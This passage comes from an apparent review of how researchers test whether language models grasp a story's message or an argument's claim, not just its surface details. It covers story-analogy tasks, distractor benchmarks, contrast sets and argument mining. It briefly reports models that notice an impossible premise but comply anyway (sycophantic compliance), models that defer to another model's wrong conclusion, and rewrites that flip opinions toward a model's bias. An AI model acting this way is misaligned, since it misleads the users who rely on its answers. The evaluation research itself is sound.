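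The break-up story is the right answer because its events correspond to Johnny's when described abstractly enough, whereas the second candidate ends in rejection and Johnny's story ends in reward (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*).

Which story matches in this triple also depends on how abstractly the message is stated. Someone who sums up the query as "hard work pays off" will find no good match, since the woman does not earn her new relationship by working for it. The stories match only at a more general level, where a bad time gives way to a good one. A model could therefore understand Johnny's story but state its message too narrowly and choose the wrong candidate.

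### Results without worked examples

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each kind of triple. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its prompts included no worked examples. The human scores come from two research assistants, who judged a total of 120 triples across the four kinds.

| Right story | Wrong story | GPT-4 | People | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | 94.0 | 98.6 | 84.3 |
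| Near | Near | 92.5 | 97.2 | 71.5 |
| Far | Far | 57.1 | 96.8 | 12.6 |
| Far | Near | 29.1 | 91.4 | 1.0 |

GPT-4 did almost as well as people when the right story shared details with the query. When only the wrong story did, GPT-4 scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it cannot simply have been guessing. People still got 91.4% of these triples right, which is good evidence that most of them have a defensible answer. That is down from 98.6% on the other triples, but with only about 30 of each kind, the drop could be due to chance.

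Sourati and colleagues used Sentence-BERT to choose the stories, so its score of 1.0% mainly confirms that the details in these triples point to the wrong answer.

The distracting stories that misled GPT-4 most were those with similar actions. The third graders in Narvaez's study had the same weakness.

### Estimating how often GPT-4 followed the details

Triples with a near right story and a far wrong one are aligned items, and those with a far right story and a near wrong one are conflict items. The *p*, *d*, *g* model from the opening section can therefore divide GPT-4's answers into grasp of the message, matching of details and guesswork:

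*d* = 0.940 − 0.291 = 0.649

*g* = 2 × (1 − 0.940) = 0.120

*p* = 1 − 0.649 − 0.120 = 0.231

By this estimate, GPT-4 grasped the message about 23% of the time and followed the details about 65% of the time. The same calculation gives about 90% and 7% for the two research assistants.

We can test this model on the other two kinds of triple. If the details favour neither story, the answers that would have followed them become guesses, and accuracy should be *p* + (*d* + *g*)/2, or about 62%. GPT-4 scored 57.1% when both candidates were far, and with about 290 such triples the difference could easily be chance. But when both candidates were near, it scored 92.5%, about 30 points above the predicted accuracy.

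Part of the explanation is that the details tend to favor the right story when both candidates are near. GPT-3.5 wrote that story to resemble the query, and Sentence-BERT scores it as the more similar of the two in 71.5% of cases. If GPT-4's detail-matching answers had followed Sentence-BERT's ranking, GPT-4 would have scored about 76%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points.

The near right stories may also be easier to understand, because the message of some is almost explicit and a model hardly has to abstract anything to find it. In one triple, the query is about a woman who is dissatisfied with a gift of perfume. In the story written to match it, two friends find a treasure with a small flaw and realise that they should cherish good fortune "without questioning its imperfections", which is very nearly the proverb about gift horses. In another triple, a parent with a daughter at college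 takes comfort from "the absence of troubling news".

Authorship is also a clue, because every near right story began as a GPT-3.5 draft, while the wrong story beside it was written by an online worker, often in clumsy English. A model that favours polished prose could pick the right story without using the query. Removing the query and measuring how often a model still chooses correctly would test for this, just as it exposed weak multiple-choice questions.

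This makes the estimate of 65% doubtful, because the correct stories in the aligned items differ in kind from those in the conflict items. A better comparison uses only the far correct stories, all of which came from ePiC's writers. Among these items, replacing a far wrong story with a near one lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 57.1% to 29.1%. If we treat the triples with two far stories as neutral, *p* is 2 × 0.571 − 1 = 0.14 and *d* is 0.56. On either estimate, GPT-4 followed the details in more than half of its answers, but it may have grasped the message in fewer than 23% of them.

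The triples with two far stories are not quite neutral. Sentence-BERT gets only 12.6% of them right, so the wrong story is usually somewhat closer to the query in these triples too. A cleaner test would have one person write all the candidates and would balance them as Niven and Kao balanced their argument test, so that each story is right for one query and wrong for another.

### Passing the hardest triples by avoiding resemblance

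Sourati and colleagues note that always choosing the story less like the query could score very well on the conflict items. Reversing Sentence-BERT's answers gives 99.0% on those items, higher than the human score, but only 15.7% on the aligned ones. The reversed answers would average 57.7% over the four kinds of triple, slightly above the tested models' average of 57.3%.

Sourati and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the models developed such a rule, because each triple came in a separate run. That is reasonable for GPT-4, which did the opposite, but less clear for UnifiedQA-11B, an older question-answering model. UnifiedQA-11B got 74.6% of the conflict items right, by far the best score of any model, but only 60.7% of the aligned items.

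The formula for *p* gives UnifiedQA-11B 0.35, higher than GPT-4's 0.23. If that value reflected its real grasp of the stories, it should have scored about 68% when the details favoured neither candidate, but it scored 61.2% with two near stories and 54.8% with two far ones. Sourati and colleagues attribute its success on the hardest triples to its training on questions in a similar format, but an unexplained tendency to choose the less similar story would produce much the same pattern.

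### The effect of worked examples

Sourati and colleagues also gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 two, four or six solved triples before each new one. With plain examples, the models chose the correct story more often when it was a far one and less often when it was a near one. GPT-4 changed only slightly, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 gained nearly ten points on the far stories and lost much of their accuracy on the near ones.

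Examples that showed the reasoning helped more. With these, the model wrote down each story's proverb before choosing. The GPT models' accuracy rose by up to 30 points when the right story was a far one, but still fell a little when it was a near one. Putting the message into words seems to have helped the models much as explaining a story helped the children in Walker and Lombrozo's experiments.

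GPT-3.5 also improved on the far stories and got worse on the near ones when it saw only examples in which the right story was near, and so resembled the query. If examples merely taught models to avoid the more similar story, these should have had the opposite effect. Something about seeing the task done, other than the kind of answer shown, must have made the model rely less on details.

### The reasons GPT-4 gave

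GPT-4 had to explain each choice, and its explanations referred to general messages rather than shared characters or places. Sourati and colleagues found three kinds of error in these explanations.

Sometimes GPT-4 gave a reason that fit the right story but chose the other one. In one case, the query was about a bee that pollinates a flower in the middle of the night, which kills the flower. The correct match was a story about a pastor who preaches for two hours at a football tournament. GPT-4 wrote that going against the expected order of things has bad consequences, which fits the pastor fairly well, but it chose a story about a suitor whose flattery fails to win a princess.

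In other cases, GPT-4 picked up the keywords but missed the message. In one story, Robbie lies about having rich parents, and the roommate who confronts him has told the same lies. The correct match is a story about a charity that befriends street children so that they can lead it to young gangsters. The shared message is presumably that it takes one to know one. GPT-4 instead chose a story about a graduate who wants to run his family's companies, on the grounds that both characters have to face reality and adjust.

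The remaining kind of reason was true of the chosen story but not of the query. In one query, a dog named Max barks ferociously at a deaf man and then lets him pass unharmed. GPT-4 matched this with a story about a woman who snubs a friend and later regrets it. It wrote that both stories involve a misunderstanding with regrettable results, but nobody in Max's story regrets anything. The correct match was a story about a sore loser who doesn't act on his threats.

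Surface similarity is unlikely to explain this last mistake, since a barking dog and a snub at a party have little in common. Some of the answers classed as matching details under the *p*, *d*, *g* model may therefore be failed attempts to find a message. It is impossible to tell how many from GPT-4's stated reasons, because it wrote each one after making its choice.

### Matching a message is not quite matching a structure

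Khojasteh and colleagues, who include two of ARN's creators, now doubt that the test measures analogy in Gentner's sense. They found three patterns among the correct answers. In some triples, the two stories follow the same sequence of events. In others, only the endings correspond. In the rest, the stories illustrate the same rule with opposite cases, such as a parent with faithful children and a parent with unfaithful ones.

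This is a fault in a test of analogy, but it is closer to a merit in a test of whether a model has found the message. A cautionary tale and a success story can teach the same lesson, and a good reader should notice. The second candidate in Johnny's triple fails to match because the man works hard and gets no raise, which contradicts the lesson of Johnny's story. The opposite ending alone would not rule it out, since a story about a man who shirks and gets no raise would illustrate the same lesson.

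The distinction also affects scores. When Khojasteh and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, to match stories by their message, it found 88% of the correct stories that were near and 47% of those that were far. When they asked it to match the stories event by event, it found 52% of each, hardly better than guessing.

In another test, the model reduced each story to a single abstract phrase and then compared only the phrases. Accuracy rose above chance on all four kinds of triple, including those where the right story had different details from the original and the wrong one had similar details. The method resembles Kintsch and van Dijk's account of reading, in which a reader reaches the gist by summarising repeatedly. The result suggests that even a small model can often extract a usable message but loses track of it when the details are still present. However, when the right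 story's details were similar to the original's, the model found it more easily with some detail left in.

The results for GPT-4 and an eight-billion-parameter model don't show how well the best current systems perform. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) found ordinary triples too easy and used a ranking version of ARN, on which GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better.

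### Plot summaries in a 2026 competition

A more recent test also had to deal with triples that models found too easy. SemEval is an annual series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language task. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, ran one on similarity between stories, using Wikipedia plot summaries of four to eight sentences. As in ARN, a system reads one story and decides which of two others is more similar to it. The definition of similarity has three parts:

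- the course of action, or sequence of events
- the outcomes, apart from results that later change
- the abstract theme, meaning the story's motifs and ideas but not its concrete setting

Human raters decided for themselves how to weigh these. In an example from their instructions, Anna loses her purse and Dan finds it and returns it. In one candidate story, Brian loses his backpack and finds it himself after searching for an hour. In the other, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and a stranger fishing with a magnet returns it. The ring story is the right answer, although a backpack is more like a purse than a ring is.

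In a pilot, language models solved most triples and people did only slightly better. Hatzel and colleagues therefore had two commercial models judge every triple and discarded those on which the models agreed. This let the raters spend their time on difficult cases, but scores on the remaining triples are weak evidence of how well models match ordinary plots.

The filter removes triples on which the two models agree. This excludes easy triples, but it also excludes those in which a vivid detail draws both models to the same wrong story, and these would best show a weakness the models share.

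People found the surviving triples hard too. Two raters agreed on 831 of 1,237, or 67%, while random choices would give about 50% agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.33, a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The raters also chose the first candidate 58% of the time. Because they all saw the candidates in the same order, some of their agreement may come from this tendency to choose the first one.

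From these figures, Hatzel and colleagues estimate that a single rater finds the best answer 78% of the time. Two such raters would agree on about 66% of triples (0.78² + 0.22²), which is close to the observed rate, and would be right about 92% of the time when they agreed. A third rater settled 208 of the disagreements, and those labels are only as reliable as one person's judgement. Hatzel and colleagues estimate that 89% of all the labels are correct. This is an upper bound, since it assumes that all raters are equally good and all triples equally hard.

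The best of the 44 systems matched the labels on 78% of the 400 test triples. It took a majority vote over repeated answers from one language model, and compared the three aspects separately when the vote was close. It may well be better than a single rater, though Hatzel and colleagues describe the two as roughly on a par. A rater's estimated accuracy against the true answers is also 78%, but the labels contain mistakes, so by the same assumptions a new rater would match them only about 72% of the time (0.78 × 0.89 + 0.22 × 0.11). The winning team also found that language models agreed with the labels more often than its own human raters did, though on just 39 triples.

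The effect of surface details on these scores is hard to determine. Comparing only the words in the summaries gave 56%, so vocabulary helped slightly. Tran and Dinh (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4*, replaced the names of people and places with labels such as "Character_A", and their best embedding model improved from 66.5% to 69.25%. They take this as a sign that names distract the model, but the gain amounts to 11 triples, and the other three models they tried got slightly worse.

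Genre is another possible shortcut. In a companion contest for embedding systems, the entries that did better on similarity also tended to place stories of the same genre close together (a correlation of 0.67). This could be because stories in a genre have similar plots, or because a system can often choose between candidates just by recognising that two stories are crime stories.

The competition cannot show whether a system has understood a story's theme in particular. Raters ticked the aspects that had contributed significantly to each decision, choosing theme in 98.6% of cases, the course of action in 69.5% and outcomes in 42.4%. People decided almost no triples without the theme, so there are too few of these to compare with the rest. The raters also agreed little on which aspects had mattered, with alphas between 0.05 and 0.11.

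A theme is also less specific than a message. Revenge is a theme, but "revenge ruins the avenger" is a message, and two revenge stories can have opposite messages. To isolate either one, a test needs triples in which one candidate shares the given story's theme or message and the other shares its events and ending. In the purse example, the ring story matches in theme, events and ending, so a system can choose it for any of the three reasons.

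## Adding distracting details and editing the argument

Researchers who match stories by their message have to find texts that happen to differ in the right way. Test-makers have more control when they edit a single text themselves. In the flood passage, they could swap the baker's canoe for a bread van, or add a sentence about the bride, without changing the main claim or the right answer. They could also keep the baker and the cake but make the passage argue against publishing near-failures, which would change the right answer.

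If a model changes its answer when we remove the canoe from the passage, the canoe was influencing it. We learn much less if the answer stays the same, because a model that ignored the passage and chose the wisest-sounding option would also give the same answer twice. Only editing the claim can show that the answer depends on it, because a reader who has found the claim would then have to answer differently.

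In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point formally about judges, which are language models that grade texts. They measure how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that shouldn't matter (invariance) and how often it changes its verdict after one that should (sensitivity). A judge that gives every text the same verdict scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit scores the reverse. Neither has to understand the text, and a high score on one measure doesn't imply a high score on the other.

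Seven judges decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits, such as a change to more formal wording, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators said should matter. A test with only harmless edits would therefore have overstated how well they judged. The thresholds were set so that the judges kept their verdicts after at least 90% of harmless edits. Looser thresholds would have caught more of the real changes but caused more false alarms. The items were short claims rather than whole arguments.

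### Distractors in reading and arithmetic

Most early experiments changed only the details. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of paragraphs from SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system marks the words that answer a question. In one example, a system correctly identified John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After Jia and Liang added that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the system answered Jeff Dean instead.

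Adding a distracting sentence lowered the average score of sixteen systems from 75% to 36%. The drop was this large partly because Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences on each system and counted the one that lowered its score most. When they added one sentence chosen at random, the systems averaged about 47%, while people's scores fell by only 3.4 points.

The type of distractor can matter more than the number. Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, gave eight small language models sentences to complete, such as "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is". All of them gave Paris a higher probability than other capitals. When the text also mentioned that Rowan lives in Indonesia, they did so much less often, but mentioning more people in other countries generally made little further difference. Adding that Rowan drives a car had a smaller effect,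 which grew gradually with more such facts. When the sentence to complete was about the person mentioned last, the sharp drop caused by mentioning other countries disappeared for all but one of the models.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a benchmark made by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. In a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire, for example, the added sentence was about the age of Claire's father. When it wrote out its steps, Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72% of the altered ones. It solved 63% of the altered problems when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem, and 81% when it was unrelated. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information raised its overall score on the altered problems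 to 78%.

Shi and colleagues also found that Codex solved every altered version of only six of the 100 problems. The best method, which split each problem into parts and took a majority vote over 20 attempts, got 93% of the altered versions right but solved every version of only 45 problems. These counts depend heavily on the number of versions per problem, which averaged 40.

### A trip to the car wash

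Distracting details also mislead much newer models, at least when the text omits the fact that matters. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to get their car washed at a place 50 metres from home and asks whether to walk or drive. Gemini and DeepSeek both recommended walking because the distance is so short, even though the car has to be there.

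Wu and colleagues call this salience bias, and their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests designed to provoke it. Each asks for a plan or calculation that depends on something impossible, and the requests include an average of six distracting numbers. The table gives an example of each kind of trap and shows how often, on average, the twelve tested models pointed out the problem and declined to go ahead.

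| Trap | Example | Items | Traps avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Carrying sand in an open funnel | 195 | 22% |
| Environmental mismatch | Navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field | 164 | 23% |
| Temporal or physiological violation | Studying tomorrow to raise a mark already published | 301 | 31% |
| Rule mismatch | Paying at a supermarket with arcade tokens | 485 | 31% |

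The models varied widely. Some often identified the problem early in their response but did the calculation anyway, which Wu and colleagues call sycophantic compliance.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed it but complied | Hard failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 37.1% |
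| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 49.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0% | 21.8% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1% | 27.8% | 59.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 59.0% |

A hard failure is supposed to mean that the model raised no objection. The hard-failure column probably also includes responses that objected only late, after much calculation. Otherwise, the published rates would add up to more than 100%.

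These percentages do not show how often the models make such mistakes in everyday use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They tested draft requests on four of the twelve models, kept those that caused failures and rewrote those that a model handled correctly. The benchmark also has no matching feasible requests, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%, just as a judge that never changes its verdict gets a perfect score for invariance.

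When requests contained more distracting numbers, models avoided fewer traps and more often focused on the calculation before noticing the problem. This trend held within each of the four kinds of trap and was steepest for missing prerequisites. But it comes from comparing different requests, and those with more numbers may also be harder in other ways. Adding distracting numbers one at a time to the same request would better test whether they cause the failures.

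### Knowing the fact and using it

A model might recommend walking to the car wash because it doesn't know that the car has to be there, or because it knows this but doesn't apply it. Wu and colleagues favour the second explanation. They took the cases in which four of the models had noticed a trap but complied, and asked again in three ways. When they asked only about the fact, without the task or the numbers, the models gave a sound answer in 90% to 97% of cases. Telling the models that the request contained an impossible premise worked about as well. Hinting that it might contain one worked in 99% of cases for GLM-5.1, 93% for Kimi K2 and just under 90% for DeepSeek R1, but only 60% for Claude Opus 4.6.

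However, the models had already mentioned the problem in all of these cases, so it is unsurprising that they knew about it. The hard failures would be a better test, because in those cases the models might not know about the problem.

In an experiment with prompts, Wu and colleagues began each request with an instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions could do the job. GLM-5.1's hard failures fell from 27.1% to 0.4%, which suggests that it had the relevant knowledge in nearly all of those cases. The share of traps avoided rose from 26% to 57% for GLM-5.1 and from 13% to 43% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two other instructions, a warning about hidden premises and a fixed two-step format, added between 18 and 22 points.

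The best instruction therefore corrected about two-fifths of GLM-5.1's failures and a third of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. In most of GLM-5.1's remaining failures, it must have detected the problem and carried on. Some of the improvement may also come from the models becoming more likely to object to any request, which only a test with feasible requests could show.

All of these experiments test how well models solve problems or find facts, so they are only indirect evidence about whether models grasp an argument. A SaliTrap request has no main claim and doesn't state the fact that the model overlooks. Still, the results suggest that a model that names the wrong main claim might find the right one if asked differently. A test-maker should therefore try more than one prompt before concluding that a model lacks the ability.

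### Edits that change the right answer

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) popularised the second kind of edit. To build a contrast set, an expert makes small changes to a test item, usually altering its right answer. In one item, the question is whether pupils should wear school uniforms, and the opinion that uniforms emphasise social divisions counts against the proposal. When the expert changes the question to whether schools should ban uniforms, the same opinion counts in favour of a ban.

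Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten benchmarks and gave a model credit for a set only if it answered the original and every edited version correctly. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, RoBERTa got 86% of the original items and 71% of the edited ones right, but only 59% of the sets. On the benchmark with the uniforms example, the figures were 90%, 86% and 79%. People did about equally well on that benchmark's original and edited items, so the edits had not simply made the items harder.

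A model that fails a contrast set has missed an important distinction, but a model can pass and still fail on edits the set doesn't include. Gardner and colleagues also advise against using a model's mistakes to choose the edits, because the test then reflects that model's quirks, which is a weakness of SaliTrap.

Most of these edits affect only a sentence or a question. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to rewrite about 2,500 whole film reviews so that each reached the opposite verdict, with no unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79% of the originals correctly but only 56% of the rewritten ones, a larger drop than BERT's.

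A review's verdict is easier to reverse than an argument, since an editor can often just change praise to criticism or 3 stars to 8. Even so, when two people edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by 42% for the shortest reviews and 16% for the longest. A long text therefore has no single smallest edit that reverses its point.

### Reversing a whole argument

The closest attempt to reverse an argument's thesis comes from research on search engines. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) prompts Gemini 3.5 Flash to reverse an argument's position while keeping at least 90% of its words. The model isn't allowed to add new reasons, so it has to deny that the existing reasons support the claim. In the flood passage, it might write that towns need not publish near-failures, because engineers elsewhere can fix a weakness without hearing of it. This keeps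 the wording close to the original, but the result is more an objection to the original argument than a case for secrecy.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, edited much longer texts. For each of 133 papers, a language model identified how the results supported the conclusions and how the conclusions supported the main findings. It then broke one of these links, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause or a large improvement into a small one, and edited the paper to match. Other copies had harmless changes, such as British spelling.

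A dozen automatic reviewers, all based on models from 2025 or earlier, reviewed the papers. The broken links made no significant difference to their scores, their tone or the number of comments about soundness. The test could detect a difference, since it clearly picked out an artificial reviewer that always pointed out the flaw. But the real reviews varied so much after harmless edits that the test could have missed a small effect. A reviewer might also detect that a claim has changed without criticising it, so a test of comprehension would have to ask for the claim directly.

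If an edit changes only the conclusion, a model can respond correctly without following the reasons. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models answered questions after reading a message from another model. The researchers reversed the message's conclusion and one supporting sentence but kept at least 95% of the text, including most of the reasoning. On two of the three benchmarks, the edit made models from two of the three families tested abandon correct answers. These models apparently gave the stated conclusion more weight than the reasons. An edit meant to reverse an argument should therefore change the reasons as well.

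### Two claims and two sets of details

The two kinds of edit work best together. The following version of the flood passage keeps the baker, the cake and the jammed gate but argues for the opposite claim.

> When the river rose at Stanbeck, the baker Joan Pettit paddled a three-tier wedding cake down Mill Street in a borrowed canoe. The cake arrived dry, and a photograph of the trip spread across the country. So did the news that the sluice gate above the town had jammed that night and come free with eleven minutes to spare. The council published the engineer's report within a week. Towns should report near-failures of their flood defences only to the engineers who can fix them. A gate that held has harmed nobody, and people who read about one narrow escape after another stop listening to warnings. Two years later a gate of the same make jammed at Oxley, hardly anyone heeded the siren, and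 forty houses flooded with people inside.

The test-maker then writes both arguments again with new details. In these versions, the sea floods a resort called Marram Bay, a postman leads a blind pony up the stairs of the Grand Hotel, and a pump stops and restarts with nine minutes to spare. Two claims and two sets of details make a family of four texts. All four come with the same question about the main claim and the same options:

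- A: Communities ought to make it known when their protection against high water has almost broken down.
- B: Communities ought to tell only specialists when their protection against high water has almost broken down.
- C: A flood brings out people's courage and invention.
- D: People in danger will risk a great deal for their animals.

The table shows how three imaginary readers answer. One finds the claim, another follows the vivid details, and the third ignores the text and always favours openness.

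| Text | Follows the claim | Follows the details | Favours openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| For publishing, baker | A (right) | C (wrong) | A (right) |
| For publishing, pony | A (right) | D (wrong) | A (right) |
| Against publishing, baker | B (right) | C (wrong) | A (wrong) |
| Against publishing, pony | B (right) | D (wrong) | A (wrong) |
| Total right | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The reader who favours openness gets half of the texts right without reading any of them. A reader who relied on the details less obviously, such as by choosing A whenever the baker appears and B whenever the pony does, could do equally well. Anyone who uses only the details has to give the same answer to both texts that mention the baker, and only one of those answers can be right. The same is true of the pony, so a reader who ignores the argument can get at most two of the four texts right, apart from lucky guesses.

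This is why a model should get credit for a family only if all four answers are right. A model that gets three right has given different answers to two texts that argue for the same thing, either because the details affected its answer or because it made a random slip. A model that is right 95% of the time on each text, independently, would get credit for only 81% of families because of random slips, so test-makers should also report the score per text. The pattern of wrong answers is also useful because it directly shows what the *p*, *d*, *g* model has to estimate.

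Full credit still doesn't prove that a model followed the reasons, because a program could earn it by finding the sentence containing "should" and choosing the option closest to it in meaning. To prevent this, the texts in some families could leave the claim unstated, or quote a council leader who recommends the opposite and then answer that recommendation.

### Chance and the number of families

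A model that guesses among the four options gets all four texts in a family right 1 time in 256 (0.4%). A more realistic minimum is 1 in 16 (6.25%), the score of a model that rules out C and D and then guesses between A and B.

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a difference of ten points between two models, such as credit for 70% of families against 60%. Both models take the same test, so the number of families needed depends on *D*, the share of families for which exactly one of the models gets credit. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level,

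families needed = 7.85 × (*D* − 0.10²) / 0.10²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the chance of detection.

| *D* | Families | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 150 | 600 |
| 0.30 | about 230 | 920 |
| 0.46 | about 350 | 1,400 |

The bottom row applies if the models' successes are unrelated (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.46). The same texts are usually difficult for different models, so 230 families is a reasonable target, and 350 is safer. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many families. The calculation has to count families rather than texts because the four texts in a family are too alike to be independent evidence.

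### Keeping the texts natural and new

A model may answer differently just because an edited text reads oddly. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) describes an attempt to delete single pieces of evidence from research papers. Only 102 of 198 deletions passed the automatic checks, because many removed too much or left the paper incoherent. Some that passed had still made the paper less coherent, so the researchers could not treat them as clean removals of evidence.

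Small edits keep the texts comparable, but they can be crude. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger changes when reversing a text's sentiment, and got more natural and varied language. For an argument, it is probably best to write all four texts from a shared outline of claims, reasons and details. The writer should start with the popular claim in half the families and the unpopular one in the rest. Otherwise the unpopular claim will always be in the text that reads like a rewrite, and a model could learn to recognise it by its style.

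Language models can help write the texts, but people need to check them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models sometimes reverse the opinion of a text they are only supposed to rewrite, mostly in the direction of their own bias. One model's rewrites switched sides for 17% of the texts against abortion and 2% of those in favour, according to an automatic classifier. Several people could each read just one text from a family, state its main claim and say whether anything sounds odd. If one text fails, the whole family has to be discarded.

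Newly written texts also limit contamination. The altered fables in MORABLES were still recognisable, so a model could remember their morals. If a test-maker reverses the argument of a famous essay, a model that remembers the original may repeat its claim, which then looks like poor reading. The story of the pony in the Grand Hotel is new, so a model has to work from the text.

This protection lasts only until the texts and answers appear online. Memorising the answer to one text would still gain a model little, because it needs all four for credit, but a leak of the whole answer key would make the test useless. Its makers should therefore keep most families private and write new ones regularly. Dycke and Gurevych's automatic method could produce new texts from each year's papers, though human checkers found that about one in ten of its edits failed to damage the reasoning as intended.

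## Finding the conclusion of an argumentative text

A program that picks the option closest to the sentence containing "should" could pass many tests of whether a model has found a text's main claim. A stricter test must include statements that look like the conclusion but are reasons for it. Such tests exist both in argument mining, the field that builds programs to analyse arguments in text, and in the entrance exam for American law schools.

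### The flood passage as a diagram

An argument diagram shows the statements in an argument, with an arrow from each reason to the statement it supports. The main conclusion is supported by other statements but doesn't support any itself. Premises are the reasons that the text leaves unsupported, and intermediate conclusions are supported by some statements and support others. An illustration makes a point memorable without giving a reason to believe it.

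Here is one way to diagram the flood passage, with the arrows written as a column.

| | Statement | Role | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Towns should publish near-failures of their flood defences. | Main conclusion | |
| B | If a town hides a near-failure, other towns stay exposed to the same weakness. | Intermediate conclusion, unstated | A |
| C | A defence that holds looks sound, however close it came to failing. | Premise | B, with D |
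| D | Engineers elsewhere can fix a weakness only if they hear of it. | Premise | B, with C |
| E | Stanbeck's council told nobody, and a gate of the same make later failed at Oxley. | Premise | B |
| F | Joan Pettit kept a wedding cake dry. | Illustration | |

Argumentation theorists call C and D linked premises, because neither supports B much without the other. If anyone could see that a defence had nearly failed, engineers elsewhere would hear of it without a published report. E is a convergent premise, meaning it supports B independently.

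An objection can be to an arrow as well as to a statement. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who infers from a wet lawn that it rained. A person who replies that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts that the lawn is wet but undercuts the inference. Similarly, if Oxley's engineers had already known about the Stanbeck gate, E would still be true but would no longer support B.

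Another reader might diagram the argument differently, for example by giving the baker a small part because she provides a contrast. A diagram still helps to distinguish between mistakes, since a reader who gives B as the main claim has followed most of the argument, while one who gives F has followed none of it.

### Words and positions that give the conclusion away

Writers may put a conclusion in the opening sentence, and they often mark it with "therefore" or "so". A model can use these cues to find the conclusion without working out which statement supports which.

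Pirozelli and colleagues built a system in which a language model lists the statements in a text, picks the main conclusion from the list and then works back to the premises. They ran it with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on 42 short arguments from a textbook and report that it found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time. One argument opens with its conclusion, that a teacher will have to approve all students, followed by "since". Another is David Hume's argument that no being's existence is demonstrable, and its conclusion comes last, after "consequently".

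Hume's argument also shows how such words can mislead. In his own wording, "therefore" comes one step before the final conclusion, in the statement that there is no being whose non-existence implies a contradiction. A program that stopped at "therefore" would return that statement instead. Pirozelli and colleagues don't compare their system with a program that only looks for marker words and positions, so it is unclear how much of the 92.5% required following the argument.

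Some of the system's few mistakes were on arguments with an unstated conclusion. It cannot get these right because it has to choose from statements it has already found in the text. Since the design causes these mistakes, they are weak evidence about the language models.

The flood passage has no conclusion marker. A test-maker could add a misleading one by joining two of the reasons: "A defence that holds looks sound, so engineers elsewhere can fix a weakness only if they hear of it." The main conclusion would be the same, but a model that relied on "so" would choose the wrong sentence.

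### Labelling sentences one at a time

Many argument-mining tests ask for a label on each sentence, such as "claim" or "premise". Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, combined 33 existing datasets into a benchmark of 46 tasks, 16 of them in argument mining. They score these 16 with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds):

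F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4.1, from 2025, did best of the eleven models on the mining tasks, averaging an F1 of 0.54 with instructions alone and 0.60 with four solved examples. These averages are weak evidence of how well it finds conclusions, since only one of the 16 tasks involves finding them. In some of the others, the model must split a document into argumentative and non-argumentative stretches, and a stretch counts as correct only if its boundaries match the answer key exactly. GPT-4.1 scored 0.21 on one of these tasks.

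The task about conclusions uses court judgments. The model gets one sentence, with a window of at least five sentences around it, and classifies the sentence as a conclusion or not. The task doesn't require reading the whole judgment, so a model could label every sentence correctly without identifying what the judgment as a whole establishes. A judgment can also contain many conclusions, most of them intermediate.

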